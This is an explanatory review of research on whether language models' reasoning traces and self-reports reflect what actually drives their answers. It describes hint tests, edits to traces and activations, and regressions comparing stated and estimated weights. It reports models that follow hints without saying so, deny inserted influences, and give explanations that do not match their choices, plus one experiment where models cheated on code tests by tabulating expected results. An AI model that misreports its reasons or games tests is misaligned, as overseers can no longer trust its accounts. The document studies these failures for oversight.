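The more basic limitation is that the judge doesn't calculate anything. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, market prices implied that Madrid had about a 74% chance of winning. GPT-4o lowered that estimate to 70%, citing Madrid's uncertain line-up and new coach, while Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it to 79%, arguing that the absence of Al Hilal's top scorer outweighed those problems. Neither text gives the size of any adjustment, so many other forecasts would also seem to follow from the same reasons. A high rating in such a case means only that the forecast is compatible with the reasons, not that they imply it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging by rubric only where no mechanical check is possible, and treating the result as weaker evidence.

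The judge rated reasoning from a special prompt that asked the models to set out their sources, evidence and weighting. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting forecasts with those from the ordinary prompt, which asked only for a short rationale, and found no significant difference in Brier score for any model. They suggest that the extra reasoning works mainly as a structured summary. If so, the judge was rating how well the models describe their forecasts, and the description may have had little effect on the forecasts themselves. But similar average scores don't settle this, because changes to individual forecasts could have cancelled out in the average.

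## Changing a step or an input and comparing the new answer

A rationale program also predicts how the answer should move when a premise changes. An auditor can therefore change a premise, ask the language model again, and compare the new answer with the prediction. This can separate explanations that a single comparison cannot distinguish. For example, several explanations fit the bridge model's 60% equally well when the base rate is one in ten, but they predict different answers when the question gives a base rate of one in twenty.

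| What produces the answer | Calculation | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons, combined correctly | 1:19 × 3 × 2 = 6:19 | 24% |
| The same reasons, with the probability multiplied instead of the odds | 5% × 3 × 2 | 30% |
| An unstated factor of 2.25, or a ratio of 6.75 for the record | 1:19 × 13.5 = 13.5:19 | 42% |
| A figure the model had settled on already | None | 60% |

The two explanations in the third row still fit the results equally well. To distinguish them, the auditor can restore the original base rate and ask the question without mentioning the contractor's record. The model should then answer 33% if an unstated factor is affecting its answer, and 18% if it was giving the record too much weight.

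### A three-step trace

Arithmetic makes the method easier to see, because nobody disputes the prediction. Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 18 pencils, and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. A language model works out how many each class gets:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 pencils.
2. 48 − 18 = 30 pencils to share.
3. 30 ÷ 5 = 6 pencils each.

An auditor can change either the question or the trace. If the auditor changes the question so that the school keeps 13 pencils, the program for this trace predicts 7 each, and the model writes a new trace from the start. To edit the trace instead, the auditor changes 48 to 53 in the first step, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. The program again predicts 7, because 53 − 18 = 35 and 35 ÷ 5 = 7.

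If the model answers 7 after the edit to the trace, it used the edited step. If it answers 10, the edit disturbed the calculation, but the result doesn't show what the step contributed. An answer of 6 is ambiguous, because the model may never have used the first step, or it may have corrected the false statement that 4 × 12 is 53.

### Hints in the prompt

Later work follows the approach of two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added cues to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. Models gave that answer and justified it without mentioning the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning trace short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026)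 cites the Lanham paper as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the prompt test to models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to each question and kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), the models acknowledged the hint in less than 20% of these cases. Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones but still far from perfect.

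These tests check for one known cue. A broader test is whether a reader of the trace can predict the model's answer to a different input, as the program did for the pencils. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) used a second language model as the reader. It received the first model's question, trace and answer, and predicted the first model's answer to a changed question. In one set of tests, only the original question contained a hint, so the second model had to judge from the trace whether the hint had affected the first model's answer.

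Hase and Potts then trained models to write traces that led to correct predictions. They scored the reader by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of hint-driven answers it correctly identified, and the share of other answers it correctly identified as not hint-driven. A reader that attributed every answer to the hint would therefore score zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It rewarded the model for disclosing when hints influenced its answers and for not claiming an influence that wasn't there, but it didn't discourage the model from following hints.

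The gains were much narrower than the headline figure suggests. The reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points when the question was changed in a more general way, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. The model seems mostly to have learned to report one kind of influence. This is useful, but a trace that mentions a professor's opinion may still omit other things that determined the answer.

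### Planted errors and models that correct them

Jia and Mu made edits like the one that changed 48 to 53. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operation. Others added a false claim, a misleading analogy or a statement ruling out the right option. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google.

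| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected openly | Wrong answer, error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors carried forward more often on the sets that were harder for the model, and the kind of edit made less difference. Changes to numbers misled the model 3.9% of the time on school maths and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. False claims in words misled it 6.5% of the time on school maths. Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answer depends on the trace on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

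Calling the written steps "decorative" claims more than the results show. Changing 48 to 53 makes the trace contradict the question, so a good solver should reject the change. A model that recalculates 48 without saying so takes that number from the question, but it may still use its written steps for everything else. The same study found that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces carried errors forward less often than the other models. A test that counted only changed answers would rate this model less faithful because it is better at catching mistakes.

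Whether a model is counted as ignoring an error or correcting it depends heavily on the labeller. When Jia and Mu had a language model relabel the continuations that hadn't carried the error forward, the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the error had carried forward, so the table's column for that outcome is much more reliable than the other two.

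Edited traces can also be unnatural. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their insertions, such as a sudden announcement that the answer is clearly option B. A model might treat such a sentence differently from its own text, so its reaction would be poor evidence of how it uses its own steps. They reply that deployed models often continue from text they didn't write, such as search results or another system's notes. This supports the test as a measure of vulnerability more than as a measure of what happens in an unedited trace.

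Both problems are smaller if the edit doesn't introduce a mistake. An auditor could change "one in ten" to "one in five" in the bridge rationale without contradicting the question. The auditor could also change the pencil question and the trace together, so that 53 pencils is the right total in both.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

Researchers can also change a step without changing any visible text. For each token a model reads or writes, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. *Activation patching* copies some of these numbers from one run into another. In the pencil example, an auditor would copy the activations from a run in which the model wrote "53" to the place where the original run had "48", while leaving the text as "48".

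*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared the two methods on a lookup task. The prompt listed facts about invented names, and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each name it reached. For every step, the researchers chose a replacement name whose later links were also in the prompt, so following the chain from the edited step would lead to one particular final answer.

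With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and patching the activations produced it 76.9% of the time, compared with about 11% for patching at a random position. On matched items, only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only patching did in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits make a model seem to rely on its steps more than it does, since the model may simply follow the altered text.

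But part of the gap may come from the patching. The correct answer has to depend on the fact in the prompt, yet when the researchers patched that fact, they got the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Patching evidently misses some real dependence, so the true figure for Qwen3-4B could lie between the two measurements.

Jia and Mu found greater reliance on the steps for harder questions, but this study did not. Qwen3-4B relied on its steps about equally at every chain length, while reliance in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can often guess or recalculate the answer to an easy school problem, but it has no stored information about invented names. The samples may also matter, because both studies used only runs in which the original answer was right, and only 120 of Qwen3-1.7B's 250 runs were usable.

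### Scoring only the questions a model got right

Starting from correct answers is convenient, but the result then describes only problems the model originally got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of this selection using arithmetic problems written as a list of steps, each calculated from earlier ones. They replaced one intermediate value with a new number and recalculated the right answer with a symbolic executor, a program that follows the dependencies exactly. This let them score every edited problem, including those where the model had got the original wrong.

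Each model received the original and the edited problem separately. The largest test gave 1,000 problems to GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI.

| | Right on the edited problem | Wrong on the edited problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Wrong on the original | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The model gave the right new answer on 50.7% of all the problems. On the 515 it had originally answered correctly, it gave the right new answer 299 times, or 58.1%. Scoring only those 515 therefore inflated the result by 7.4 points.

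A short derivation gives the size of this gap in general. Let C be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer to the edited problem is right. The average of A, written E[A], is the score on all problems. The product AC is 1 only when both answers are right, so the score among correct originals is E[AC]/E[C]. The gap is

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

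The numerator of the middle expression is the *covariance* of A and C, which is positive when the two tend to be 1 together. The denominator is the share of originals the model got right. For GLM-5.3, the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074.

Scoring only the problems the model originally got right doesn't change its measured accuracy after an edit if it got every original right, or if being right on the original is uncorrelated with being right after the edit. It can also lower the measured accuracy. Suppose many right answers come from copying a number in the prompt that stays the same when the edit changes the correct answer. The model gets those originals right and the edited versions wrong, so scoring only the problems it originally got right would make it look worse.

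Pan and Pan found positive gaps, from 1.6 to 7.4 points, in all four tested models whose accuracy was below 100%, but two of the gaps could easily be chance. Differences in the number of steps accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. Problems with fewer steps were generally easier both before and after the edit, so keeping the originals that the model answered correctly left a larger share of easy problems. The main analysis also counted missing answers as wrong, which made the gaps somewhat larger.

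Pan and Pan call the score faithfulness, but their design can't separate faithfulness from arithmetic skill. The model solves the edited problem from scratch, and its score of 50.7% is almost the same as its 51.5% accuracy on the original problems, so many of the failures may be ordinary miscalculations.

A rationale program is built from the model's own steps, so it can test whether the model relies on its trace even when the trace is wrong. Suppose the model misread 18 as 8 in the pencil problem, calculated (48 − 8) / 5, and answered 8. If an auditor then changes 48 to 53 and the model repeats its mistake, it will answer 9. An executor that uses the correct method would expect 7 and mark this as a failure, whereas the rationale program would predict 9.

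### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for measures that don't need a new edit for every task. They treat a response as a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In a faithful response, the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought. They break this condition into three requirements.

| Requirement | Definition | How the bridge rationale could fail it |
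|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low | It lists considerations that fit any answer |
| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is about zero | The prompt mentions a penalty clause that affects the answer but not the trace |
| Necessity | Changing C changes A | The model would answer 60% whatever it had written |

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if the trace determines the answer, and one bit if the trace leaves two equally likely answers. I is mutual information, which here measures how much more someone who has read the trace would learn about the answer by reading the prompt.

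Sufficiency is weaker than validity, because a trace that ends "so it must be 60%" fully determines the answer even if its steps imply 40%. Sufficiency also doesn't imply necessity, because a reader can infer the answer from a post-hoc rationalisation that had no effect on the model.

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the trace to another language model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer. They test the other two requirements with two methods. One blocks the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace inside the model and measures how much the answer's probabilities change. The other calculates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's internal representation, then compares the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the trace's.

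They checked these measures on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases, and those of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. Both rates are far above the rate of under 20% in the 2025 study, so results from one set of models and hints don't transfer well to another. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and sensitivity measures, but as less faithful on one measure of necessity, based on blocking access to the trace.

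The reversal may occur because a capable model can often reach the same answer from the prompt alone. Blocking the trace then changes little, even if the model was using it. The validation is also weak because it compares only two models, and a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

The training experiments are more informative. Jia and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic questions with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the models increasingly followed the hint but rarely mentioned it. When the training was changed so that only chain-of-thought tokens directly updated the weights, the models mentioned the hint much more often and did better when it was wrong.

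In another experiment, models learned to fix faulty code but could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results. The modified training didn't stop the cheating, but the plan to cheat appeared in the trace far more often. A third model, trained without any hints, later followed wrong hints about as often as a model with ordinary training, but its traces usually revealed the hints.

### Dependencies in the text and in the predictions

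The measures so far treat the trace as one block. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the links between individual steps with how the model's own predictions depend on those steps. A capable language model first draws a graph of the trace, linking each step to the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could derive it. In the pencil trace, the third step depends only on the second, because 30 ÷ 5 doesn't use the 48.

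The researchers then measure how the model's probabilities for a step change with the earlier text it can see. Call the information it gets from the linked steps D₂, and the additional information it gets from all other earlier steps D₁. The unfaithfulness score is

D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

If the model predicts "6 pencils each" as well from the question and step 2 as from the whole trace, D₁ is zero for that step. If adding step 1 changes the prediction, the model depends on something the text doesn't present as a reason.

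To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B either an endorsed final answer or an outline of the steps, and told it not to mention this help in its reasoning. The table shows average scores, in percent.

| Questions | Score for | No help | Secret answer | Secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | Final answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
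| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

A secret answer raised the score of the final step, and a secret outline raised the score of the whole trace, so the measure can roughly locate the hidden influence. Most of the changes are small compared with the baseline scores of 18% to 26% when nothing was hidden. Some of that baseline may come from errors in the graph, since any link the graph-drawing model misses counts as hidden dependence. Lee and colleagues, in their work on labelling traces, found that links are much harder for language models to identify than types of step. Liu and colleagues report similar conclusions with other graph-drawing models, but those models could miss the same links.

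The model also tended to be less certain of final answers with higher unfaithfulness scores, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. The scores had no consistent relationship with whether the answers were right. Training aimed at lowering the scores had little effect. On MATH, a smaller model's unfaithfulness score was 17.3% before training, 19.8% after standard training, and 19.7% after training for faithfulness. Combining faithfulness training with a method that removes irrelevant steps brought the score to 18.3%, still higher than before training.

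Wei and colleagues estimate the links without a graph. They delete each part of the prompt and trace in turn, record the change in the log-probability of every later part, and fit a linear model that gives each earlier part a weight. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of parts, so the method is practical for long traces. Its weights predicted the effects of deletions better than a leading alternative, by up to 15–30% on school maths.

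Deleting one step at a time can miss the importance of repeated information. If a trace includes "30 pencils to share" twice, removing either sentence barely affects the answer, so both get a weight near zero even though the answer needs one of them. A version of the method also deletes some pairs of steps, which should help, but a sum of separate weights can't represent the fact that either step can stand in for the other.

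### Answers settled before the trace ends

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found signs that models settle on an answer before the trace reaches it. It counted a model as committed once its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 30%, and also checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average across nine models and seven sets of questions, but agreement ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and question set.

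The researchers counted about 168,000 disagreements, using categories that overlap. In 58% of them, the trace continued while the internal estimate barely changed. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so much of this text seems to have had no effect on the answer. But the method looks only for the correct answer, so it can count a trace as agreeing with the internal estimate when the model settled early on a wrong answer.

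In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure the importance of a reasoning step without access to the model's activations. They stop a trace after a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and record the share of completions that reach the original answer. The step's importance is the change in this share when the step is added. In one geometry problem, the model began two steps with "Alternatively, maybe" and proposed looking for an error in each. The first step had no measurable effect, while the second, in which the model found a misplaced point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

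Steps like the second one are rare. In traces by Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps changed the share by a reliable 10 points or more. Turning on the thinking mode raised accuracy, mainly because more responses were likely to end in the right answer from the first step onward. Such responses rose from 24% to 61% of the total.

A step can be necessary even if its score is zero. Nearly every attempt at the pencil problem will calculate 48, so writing it down hardly changes the chance of reaching 6, but replacing it with 53 could still change the answer. An auditor may want to use both resampling, which shows where the outcome was decided, and editing, which shows what the later steps use.

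Du and colleagues also applied their method to the hint test. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, whether people in 100 short anecdotes had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces had at least one important step. With a hint, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. So in most of the hinted traces, no step made a difference to the verdict, including any that mentioned the hint. Acknowledging a hint is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning around it mattered.

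People and language models usually judge which steps of a trace are important from its text. Du and colleagues tested how well this works by asking language models to pick out the important steps. The best model did better than chance, but scored about one-ninth of what the measurement noise would allow. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in wrong answers. Among the top 0.5% of steps they chose, 55% to 60% were important, compared with 8% to 16% on traces that ended in right answers. A translator who decides from the wording alone which steps matter will probably make similar mistakes.

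### Models that deny what influenced them

Asking the model what influenced it is even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists that almost always include Einstein, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They added a sentence to the model's own reasoning with an instruction to leave him out and a reason, which was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). They then asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

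| Model | Expected name on the list: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Admits the extreme reason | Admits the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences strongly affected the answers, but the models mostly gave other explanations, such as a preference for a wider range of fields. Qwen3-235B usually acknowledged the plausible reason, so it could report this kind of influence, but it rarely acknowledged the extreme one. Hao and colleagues counted an acknowledgment only if the model repeated the reason and presented it as its own, which may have excluded some partial acknowledgments.

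The insertions are artificial, but the models didn't treat them as somebody else's instructions. In a case study, a model attributed the omission to the user when the sentence was in the user's message, but wrote as if the decision were its own when the same sentence was in its reasoning.

An auditor may find two rationales for the same answer. Here the trace contains the sentence that changed the list, but the later explanation omits it. A program built from the explanation would encode a preference for variety and wrongly predict that Einstein returns to the list if the user asks for physicists only.

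### Whether forecasters can name their cruxes

Forecasts rarely come with a program that can calculate the correct new answer, so it would help if the model could at least identify the facts that would change its forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, using 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They define a *crux* as a question that the same model answers differently across repeated forecasts and whose answer could have changed the conclusion.

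A model first listed the cruxes it expected. Then it or a similar model made many separate forecasts of the same event, and another step compared the forecasts in pairs to list the factual questions on which they differed. The researchers pooled the two lists, grouped cruxes that the same evidence would settle, and counted the share of groups with cruxes from both lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from.

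| Events | Groups with cruxes from both lists | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus questions | 39.9% | 70.9% |

A result below the shuffled figure means that the two lists are mostly about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Before one game, for instance, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the gap for basketball from about 25 points to 16. Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to the full set, but for the basketball games they still missed many of the questions in that set.

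The test's design explains some of the gap. On the Metaculus questions, the model that listed cruxes in advance wasn't given the web search results used in the forecasts. That can't explain the basketball result, where it had all the same scouting reports. Reber and colleagues also weight every crux equally, so missing a trivial one counts as much as missing the most important one.

Their definition also excludes facts shared by all the forecasts. If every forecast for the bridge used a base rate of one in ten, the base rate wouldn't be a crux, even though changing it to one in twenty would lower the implied answer from 40% to 24%. A model that named the base rate in advance would get no credit for it. Reber and colleagues didn't directly test whether the answer to each named question changes the forecast, which would require giving the model that answer and asking it to forecast again.

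## Comparing stated weights with weights estimated from choices

Editing a question or a trace shows what affected a single answer. A language model's output can also include broader claims, such as that it gives safety more weight than speed, which no single answer can confirm. We can test such a claim by fitting a behavioural model to hundreds of the language model's choices and comparing the fitted weight for each factor with the factor's stated importance.

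### One decision with four attributes

Suppose a city asks a language model to choose between two bids for its bridge. Each bid has a rating of low, medium or high on four attributes, coded as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute, d is bid A's code minus bid B's, so it runs from −2 to 2. A logistic regression then describes the choice as

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

The constant β₀ captures any tendency to pick whichever bid is labelled A. The other coefficients are the weights, and the researcher estimates them from the model's earlier choices. The weights below are invented, and β₀ is set to zero.

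| Attribute | Bid A | Bid B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | High | Medium | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Contractor's record | High | Low | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Durability | Medium | High | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Speed | Low | High | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 80% that the model chooses A. The main driver is the attribute whose contribution most favours the chosen bid, here the contractor's record. Safety has a larger coefficient, but the bids differ by two levels on the record and only one on safety.

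If the model's stated reason for choosing A is safety, that reason conflicts with the regression for this choice, though it would correctly describe the model's priorities in general. The question "what mattered most?" can refer to this choice or to those general priorities, so an auditor has to specify which.

The same method works for people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fits a similar regression to clinical decisions by language models and by 25 physicians.

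### Predicting the choice and naming the reason

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this kind of regression to check models' statements about their choices. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. For each of the three themes, the researchers fitted the regression to 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. Every problem appeared in four versions, with the attributes in different orders and the labels A and B swapped, and the model answered each version three times. Each answer was one line giving the choice and the single most important attribute. The researchers tested four families of small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each at a higher and a lower reasoning setting.

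| Theme | Regression predicts the model's choice | Model names the regression's main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The choices clearly follow some set of priorities, since a rule that gives every attribute the same weight predicts only 69% of them. The models also didn't name attributes at random. In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, and the regression rarely identified them as the driver. Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief", meaning that a model acts on fairly stable priorities but can only partly report them.

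The gap between 80% and 61% is partly due to how the main analysis defines the driver, which is the attribute that most favours the option the regression predicts, even if the model chose the other one. The regression predicts the wrong option about 20% of the time. If a model always names an attribute that favours its own choice, it can't agree with the regression in those cases. Agreement in the remaining cases would then be 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

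For three of the four model families, more reasoning raised agreement on the attribute in all three themes. GPT-5-nano's agreement on the software theme, for instance, rose from 37% to 55%. Agreement fell for the fourth, Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separate model rather than a setting.

Freedman and Toni also had the model score, in a new chat, how decisive each attribute difference was, from 0 to 1. The attribute with the highest score matched the regression's driver 61.3% of the time, so this method was no better overall. In three of the model settings, the models usually gave positive scores even to attributes on which the two options were tied. A tied attribute can't decide the choice, so these scores must partly reflect what matters in general.

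### Whether the regression is at fault

A regression only approximates how the model chooses, so when it disagrees with the model's report, the report may be right. For example, a model might reject any bid with low safety, however good the rest of the bid is. A sum of weighted differences can't represent that rule, and the regression would spread the rule's effect over several coefficients.

A model may not have a single set of weights, even though a regression fitted to its choices would return four coefficients. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between the prices for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The answers violated this and similar rules by large amounts, and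 no single scale of value could reproduce them.

In reply, Freedman and Toni fitted two more flexible models to the same choices. One has separate coefficients for differences of one level and two levels. The other is a table that estimates the probability for each combination of differences, borrowing from the simpler model where it has little data, so it can represent something like the safety rule. Agreement with the attribute the language model named stayed between 60.5% and 61.0%. Any two of the three behavioural models picked the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases. The form of the regression can therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

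Many of the disagreements occur when the top two attributes contribute almost equally. In the bid example, the record contributes 1.6 and safety 1.0, a margin of 0.6. Freedman and Toni sorted the test cases by this margin, now using the driver of the option the model actually chose. The models named a different attribute in 42% of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins and in 11% in the quarter with the largest. Naming the runner-up is hardly a false report when the margin is small, but the disagreements in the quarter with the largest margins are harder to excuse.

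The most direct answer comes from removing attributes from the prompt. In 314 cases where the model named one attribute and the regression identified another, the researchers removed one or the other.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changes: the regression's driver | Choice changes: the attribute the model named |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

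Where the stated and estimated weights disagree, the regression is usually better at identifying what the choice depends on, although the named attribute often matters too. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since any two answers to the same problem, repeated or reordered, matched only 73% of the time. But this applies to both columns, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

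A further test used plans for protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, each described by six attributes. The regression predicted 85% of one model's choices and 89% of another's. The first model named the attribute that, according to the regression, drove the choice 64% of the time, and the second did so 56% of the time.

All of these problems list their attributes with clear levels. In ordinary text, a researcher has to measure the attributes first, and the result can depend heavily on the method. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people say they value in AI responses with the qualities their ratings reward. The relationship was almost zero (0.08, which could be chance) with one way of measuring the qualities, but strong (0.93) with another, which used other participants' perceptions of each AI model. A researcher who had tried only the first would have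 concluded that people don't know their own priorities.

### Weights that the researchers chose

Nobody knows the true weights behind an ordinary rationale, so an auditor can only compare two imperfect estimates, one from the model's report and one from the regression. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the true weights themselves.

Researchers invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the five attributes. They then fine-tuned (further trained on specific examples) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices per character that followed those weights. The examples never included the weights.

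After the training, each model made new choices for every character, and a regression estimated the weights behind those choices. In separate chats, the model considered further choices and reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights and estimated weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and estimated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
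| The same, but with reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and estimated weights, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Ordinary rationales have no equivalent of the first row. The researchers knew the weights that had generated the examples, so they could check that the models had learned those weights and that the regression could recover them.

Random weights also keep a model from guessing its weights from general knowledge. Most people like high ceilings, so a model that reports liking them may just be describing people. With random weights, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the third row confirms that general knowledge barely helped. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they never saw those choices in the same chat.

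A correlation of 0.5 is real but modest, and means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the estimated weights. For the last row, the researchers showed the models correct reports for half the characters, then tested the models on the other half. The correlation there was 0.75, so the reports account for over half of the variation. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

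The improvement also carried over to preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of, for example, what Jean Valjean looks for in a cereal. Training on the original characters raised the correlation between reported and estimated weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because these are the preferences an auditor usually cares about. But common sense can again help the models report accurate weights, because it shapes both the choices and the reports. The new decisions also had the same format as the old ones, so the result doesn't show that the training would help a model explain a diagnosis or a forecast.

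Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on a much wider range of behaviour. Their system looks for odd responses to ordinary prompts and tests what causes them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this on new kinds of prompts. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, which the training hadn't covered.

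### Accurate reports can come late or not at all

A model can learn to make choices without learning to describe them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and tested them throughout training. At an early checkpoint, Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the training never included a report. Smaller models in the same family learned the choices about as well but didn't learn to report them. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

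The 32-billion-parameter model made consistent choices at the early checkpoint, but its explanations of them were mostly wrong, so consistent behaviour is poor evidence that a model can report its reasons.

Even an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might have learned separately how to choose for Macbeth and what to say about him. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but they also note that the reports may reflect stored knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision as it happens.

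Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each part of a model's added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 matched models with inaccurate ones. So models that report accurately seem to use more of the same parts for both tasks. But the two groups' scores overlap too much to tell from a score whether any one model reports accurately. The researchers also note that an accurate model with a low score might just have learned the right thing to say.

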